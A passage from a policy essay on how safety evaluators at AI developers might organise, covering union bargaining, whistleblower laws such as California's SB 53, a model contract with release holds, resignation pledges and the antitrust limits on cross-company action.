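Bargaining adds a difficulty because management can end its own pause as soon as a rival catches up, but it can't cancel a contract term without the union's agreement. The term is worth having because it is binding, but that also makes it dangerous if the rival is more reckless. On balance, the objection is weak against short minimum periods and serious against long delays at a single company.

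### Who should hold this power?

A release can affect millions of people, none of whom elected the developer's staff. Evaluators with the power to hold up a model might delay something useful, such as a tool that finds security flaws before criminals do. They might also use that power as leverage in unrelated disputes. People who support a military contract can fairly ask why engineers, rather than an elected government, should decide whether the armed forces get a model.

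The usual reply is that nobody elected the executives either. A few managers and directors now decide on releases, and at least one of them is also spending heavily to influence elections. Bargaining would not transfer that decision to the staff, who could win only what management agreed to, and a legislature could override the agreement.

This answers the objection that staff would take over a public power, but management and the union are both unelected, and neither represents the public. They might agree to shorter testing and higher pay, and the people who bear the risk would have no say.

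The physician Constantine Manthous raised a similar concern about health-care unions in 2014. He proposed organisations that would press for patient safety and leave out pay and conditions that did not affect care. Management would have less to offer a safety union on this model in exchange for dropping its safety demands. Ash and colleagues reply that employers exploit selfless staff. Nurses who skip breaks and work unpaid hours to protect patients hide the fact that their hospital has too few nurses, and some eventually leave the profession. Similarly, evaluators who quietly work weekends to finish the tests make an unrealistic launch date look reasonable to everyone else. A safety union probably has to address its members' workload to be useful to the public.

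### More caution than management alone?

Bargaining would be worthwhile if management and AI staff together released models more carefully than management does alone, even if the staff were imperfect at protecting the public.

Contract terms can be written so that staff can use them to slow a release but not to speed it up. If a contract sets a minimum testing period and lets evaluators keep their names off incomplete reports, management can still test for longer or cancel the launch. Employees who want a faster release might not ask for such terms, but they could not use them to force one. At worst, the terms would have no direct effect on safety.

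The indirect effects could still reduce caution. A bitter dispute could make testing worse, a strike could leave a model in use without proper monitoring, and management could move testing to people outside the union. A union would also make it easier for staff to resist a pause that threatened their jobs or shares, because its members would already know each other and have elected leaders and possibly a strike fund. OpenAI's staff resisted their board without a union.

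The likely gain therefore differs between companies. If political donations are any guide, Anthropic's staff and management want fairly similar things, so bargaining might change little under the current leadership, though it could preserve existing practices under a later one. At OpenAI, the donors among the staff openly disagree with the company's president, so bargaining could change more there. But a union would have to represent all the staff, whose views may differ from those of the donors.

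Researchers would struggle to measure the effect on safety as they have for hospitals, because there are only a few leading developers and serious accidents are too rare to compare from year to year. Counting the problems that staff report could be misleading, because the number would probably rise if evaluators felt safer reporting them, as reports of minor injuries seem to have done in the union mines. Better measures would be the days spent testing each model, the share of planned tests that evaluators finished before launch, and how often a written objection changed the date or conditions of a release.

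## What could contracts and new laws add?

Bargaining law gives safety staff little protection when they object for the public's sake, and no right to discuss the release. Newer whistleblower laws give them more protection, and a contract could give them the right to discuss releases if a developer agreed to sign one. Staff covered by neither can still act together, at some legal risk.

### Whistleblower laws in California, Europe and Washington

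California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and offers employees two levels of protection. Any employee of a developer subject to the Act may report a breach of the law, including a misleading public statement about the company's management of catastrophic risks. Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

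SB 53 defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Evaluators plainly qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading would also include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The definition depends on safety duties and does not exclude supervisors or managers, so a red-team lead who has no rights under the NLRA can still rely on SB 53. It does leave out contractors, although developers often use them to attack and test models.

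The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack of any size does not count if a person directs the model to carry it out.

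These limits are strict, but evaluators may find SB 53 easier to satisfy than British law on how probable the harm must be. A 5 per cent chance that a model will help to kill thousands of people is plausibly a foreseeable and material risk, even though the deaths are far from likely.

Under SB 53, covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not protect reports to the press. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), these developers must give the person who reported a monthly update and send officers and directors quarterly summaries.

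An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, ask for a court order and, if successful, recover legal fees, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a negligible amount for a large developer.

The EU relies on its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which since 2 August 2026 has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 leaves relatives out, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Under the directive, the employer has to prove that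 any punishment after the report had another cause. National laws set the compensation, so it varies by country.

An evaluator in Dublin or Paris could report that a developer had skipped a risk assessment that the AI Act requires, or was very likely to skip one. The directive would not clearly help if the company had met every requirement and the evaluator still thought the model too dangerous. It also does not cover Google DeepMind's London staff, because Britain has left the EU.

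The United States has no federal law of this kind yet. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company. Someone who won a retaliation claim would get their job back, twice the lost pay and compensation for other losses. The company could not use an employment contract to remove these rights or to force the dispute into private arbitration.

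The bill covers breaches of federal law and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but argue that an employer could use any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence against a claim that it failed to respond. This is a particular problem before a release, because an evaluator who reports a new danger promptly may do so before management has had time to respond. Gitau and colleagues would delete the wording about failure to respond and add breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53.

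In early December 2026 the bill was not law. In June 2026, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed six cosponsors and no Senate action since the bill went to committee in May 2025. That same month, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), and Congress was still working on it in December. If Congress leaves out the whistleblower text, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027.

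All three measures protect a person who reports something, but none entitles safety staff to attend the meeting where management decides, or to get an answer before the launch. Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco uses the anonymous channel ten days before a release. The company can lawfully send its first update after a month and tell its directors at the end of the quarter, by which time customers may have been using the model for weeks. The evaluator could go to the attorney general instead, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that this official has no clear mandate to act unless the developer has broken a law.

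### What became of the Right to Warn letter

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June he and twelve others signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked developers for four commitments.

Developers have moved furthest on the first, to stop using contracts or shares to suppress criticism about risks. OpenAI had dropped its threat to vested shares just before the letter appeared, and Anthropic later made its commitment on non-disparagement clauses. But staff at Google DeepMind in London were still protesting against their lifelong clause in November 2026. Wilkins reported that one of them told the *Washington Post* that leaks were often "the only way that people find out" about AI's harms.

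The second was an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 now requires large developers to provide part of this, and their directors must at least see summaries of the reports. No leading developer appears to offer an anonymous route to outside experts.

The letter also asked for a culture of open criticism, which is hard to verify from outside. The July 2026 petition suggests that criticism has become easier, at least when staff address it to the government.

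The last and boldest request was that developers promise not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed. No leading developer appears to have agreed. Their reluctance is understandable, since a test report can contain instructions for defeating a safeguard. The EU directive comes closest to providing this protection, because it covers public disclosure if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent.

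### A model agreement

A developer could sign a contract that gives its safety staff more than any of these laws require. The strongest would be a union contract, which management could not rewrite alone. However, an American developer could refuse to discuss the parts that concern releases. Without a union, a developer could still write terms on job security and shares into each person's employment contract. Safety staff would need to found and run any representative body themselves, because American law forbids employer-dominated committees.

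The table sets out six terms, most of them with precedents in other industries.

| Term | Legal gap it fills | How the developer might abuse it | How staff might abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff elect two representatives | The law gives nobody a protected role in speaking for staff about a model's danger to the public | Move a representative to work far from new models | Stand for election mainly to gain job security |
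| Representatives see all test results | A union's right to information covers only what it needs for bargaining | Deliver thousands of pages the night before, or mark the worst results secret | Leak results to stop a launch |
| Management consults them for ten working days before a major release | Neither American nor British law requires management to discuss the release | Decide first and consult as a formality, or call the launch a "preview" | Keep asking for more data to use up the time |
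| They can trigger a hold of up to five working days while an outside arbitrator decides | Labour boards and tribunals rule long after the launch | Launch anyway and pay damages | Use holds as leverage over pay |
| The company can dismiss safety staff only for just cause | American employers can usually dismiss people at will, and British tribunals rarely restore jobs | Abolish the post instead | Present poor work as dissent |
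| Shares vest early after proven retaliation | Back pay shrinks once the person finds a new job, and may not include shares | Settle every case so that nobody proves anything | Provoke a dismissal to collect the shares |

Careful drafting can prevent much of this abuse. The ten days should start only when the representatives have the complete file, including a list of tests the company planned but did not run. The representatives might then have five days to object in writing, and management might have the other five to reply. The agreement should define "release" to include previews and wide internal use. To reduce leaks, representatives could read the results on a secure system that records who opened what.

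The hold is the most ambitious term. It would work best if the arbitrator decided only whether the company had run the tests its own policy promised and whether it had answered a serious objection with evidence, not whether the model is safe. An arbitrator with technical training could decide those two questions in five days. If the company had failed to do either, the arbitrator could order it to finish the tests or write a proper reply before launching. Management would still make the final decision. If the arbitrator did not rule in time, the hold would end.

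A developer that expects a new model to earn $1 million a day would lose about $7 million from a full hold. Allowing one hold per model would limit that cost, and a separate contract date for pay talks would make holds less useful as leverage. The harder problem is a company that launches during a hold. A contract can set a payment for each day of breach, but American courts won't enforce the sum if they consider it a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the harm. Evaluators lose little of their own money from an early launch, so the agreement should also let the union ask a court to enforce the hold itself.

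Managers have no rights under the NLRA, but the power to trigger a hold would probably not turn the representatives into managers, because they only bring the complaint, as a union brings a grievance, and the arbitrator decides. The NLRB has not considered such a case.

Congress is considering a hold that the government would control. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside auditors would assess the largest developers. If an auditor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to a cabinet secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then immediately suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This would be much more powerful than an arbitrator's hold, but it would not help an evaluator who complained that the company had skipped a third of the tests. The bill would also create one national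 standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If the bill displaced SB 53's safety duties, Californian staff would have fewer breaches of state law to report.

A just cause term would shift the burden of proof from a dismissed employee to the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An at-will employee in that position has to prove retaliation, whereas a just cause term would require the company to prove the misconduct to an arbitrator. The term should also cover reorganisations, for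 example by guaranteeing a comparable safety job for a year if the company abolishes someone's post.

Early vesting would make retaliation more expensive. Executives' contracts at technology companies often include a similar clause, which vests shares early if a new owner buys the company and dismisses the executive. If the evaluator with $1.2 million in unvested shares finds an equivalent job three months after an unlawful dismissal, the developer owes $175,000 under the NLRA. The federal bill would double that to $350,000, but the total would be only $150,000 if the shares did not count, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. Full vesting would cost the company another $1.2 million.

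A payment that large might tempt someone to provoke a dismissal. Limiting it to the shares due in the next year would reduce the temptation, and the payment, $400,000 here, would still exceed the back pay. To stop a developer from settling every case without admitting anything, the contract could let the employee insist on a ruling. It could also presume retaliation if the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise, as Gitau and colleagues propose for the federal bill.

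Outside evaluators need a separate clause. Gitau and colleagues point out that people at independent testing organisations often have no employment or paid contract with the developer, so even the federal bill might not cover them. A developer could promise in its access agreement not to end an organisation's access because it reported an unwelcome finding.

Developers would probably accept the job protections more readily than the hold, because the protections cost nothing unless the company dismisses someone and could help it recruit people who care about safety. A hold gives an outsider temporary power over the company's most valuable product. If staff could get only some of these terms, access to test results and just cause would be a sensible place to start, because a representative who cannot see the evidence or who fears being fired over a dispute has little use for a hold.

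### The pledge to resign

Staff who cannot get a contract could promise each other to resign if their employer crosses a stated line. They would not need recognition or agreement from the company. Everyone should sign the same text, since slightly different promises would leave management unsure what would trigger the resignations.

A trusted third party could hold the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed the pledge. The pledge could also take effect only after, say, 30 of 40 evaluators had joined, and the third party could keep even the count secret until then, so that nobody would have to be the first to take a visible risk.

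Choosing the line that would trigger resignations is harder. A promise to resign over something minor isn't believable, because people will not give up millions of dollars over one bad test result. But if staff wait for something very serious, resigning may come too late to help. The line should also rest on facts that the company does not control. If staff promise to leave when the company releases a model it rates "Critical" without adequate safeguards, management decides both the rating and what is adequate. It is easier to check whether the company has released a new flagship model before an outside evaluator has reported on it.

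Even a clear line may not make the threat credible. If each of the 40 evaluators held $1.2 million in unvested shares, together they would be promising to give up $48 million. Some could recover much of this from a new employer, but others have visas or families to consider, and no court would force them to resign. They could make the promise costlier to break by depositing money that goes to charity if they stay. Job offers would help more, as Microsoft's did in 2023. Non-profit research organisations could prepare to hire people who leave, but they would need real work and enough money for dozens of highly paid specialists at once.

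An employer has several ways around a pledge. It can time large bonuses for the month after a launch, move signatories to less important work, or release the model in steps too small to trigger the pledge. It can train replacements or have AI agents run more of the tests. In the United States, it might also be able to dismiss known signatories before they act. Under the *Orchard Park* reasoning, the NLRA probably does not protect a pledge made purely for the public's benefit, and a promise to resign is not a report under SB 53. British staff often have to give one to three months' notice, so the model could be on sale before they stopped work.

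A pledge may be useful even if nobody ever resigns. Before management makes a particular decision, the board would know how many of the company's own specialists would object to it. Job candidates would also have reason to ask a developer that calls itself careful why none of its staff had signed.

### When staff of several developers act together

A pledge at one company could help a more careless rival. Staff at several developers could address this by signing the same pledge or demanding the same testing period, but this raises an antitrust question. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some free-market critics see little difference between companies that fix prices and workers who jointly set terms for their labour, and American courts once used the Act against unions.

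Congress responded with an exemption from antitrust law. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is "not a commodity or article of commerce", and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 limits court orders against workers in a labour dispute. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read the laws together and held that a union is exempt if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. Workers may organise across a whole industry, as Hollywood's writers did in their 2023 strike against many studios.

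AI staff would be safest legally if their demands covered only their own working conditions. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), butchers' unions in Chicago had won contracts that stopped food shops from selling fresh meat after 6 p.m. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust exemption covered this limit on sales because it was so closely tied to the butchers' working hours. Evaluators at three developers could probably all demand a 35-hour limit on weekly testing, even if it slowed some launches. A demand that no developer release a model before June would be much harder to defend, because it restricts the product directly.

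The public motive adds some doubt, since *Hutcheson* refers to a union's self-interest. The Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals* offers some help. American dockworkers had refused to load cargo bound for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, and the Court held that this was still a labour dispute under the 1932 Act, despite the political motive. But the case was about whether a court could order them back to work, not about antitrust liability. In another case that year, the Court held that the same union's boycott broke the NLRA's rules against pressuring companies outside a dispute.

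Who takes part also matters. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court treated this as illegal price-fixing, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence. The lawyers were independent businesses, and freelance red-teamers might be too. Involving company officers is riskier, because if executives from two developers join the same pledge to delay their models, a court could see an agreement between the companies.

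The Supreme Court said in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a union can also lose its exemption by making a deal with one employer against another. A developer might well offer its staff an extra month of testing if they promise to impose the same month on its rivals. The staff should refuse, but they remain free to decide on their own to ask every developer for the same terms.

No court has applied these cases to AI researchers, and a developer might hesitate to sue its own staff. But a successful antitrust claimant recovers three times its losses, which is enough to frighten people who organise in their spare time. Negotiating separately at each company would lower the risk, and so would a rule against sharing launch dates, prices or test results. Petitions to the government are much safer, because American law generally protects them even when competitors sign together. In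 the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Albany* (1999) that competition law does not apply to collective agreements meant to improve working conditions.

The companies face a stricter version of the same problem, since no labour exemption covers an agreement among developers to slow down. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had tried to use the annual defence bill to give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption. If developers could lawfully agree on a common testing period, one company's staff could ask for more time without helping a rival, but the companies would decide how long the period lasted.
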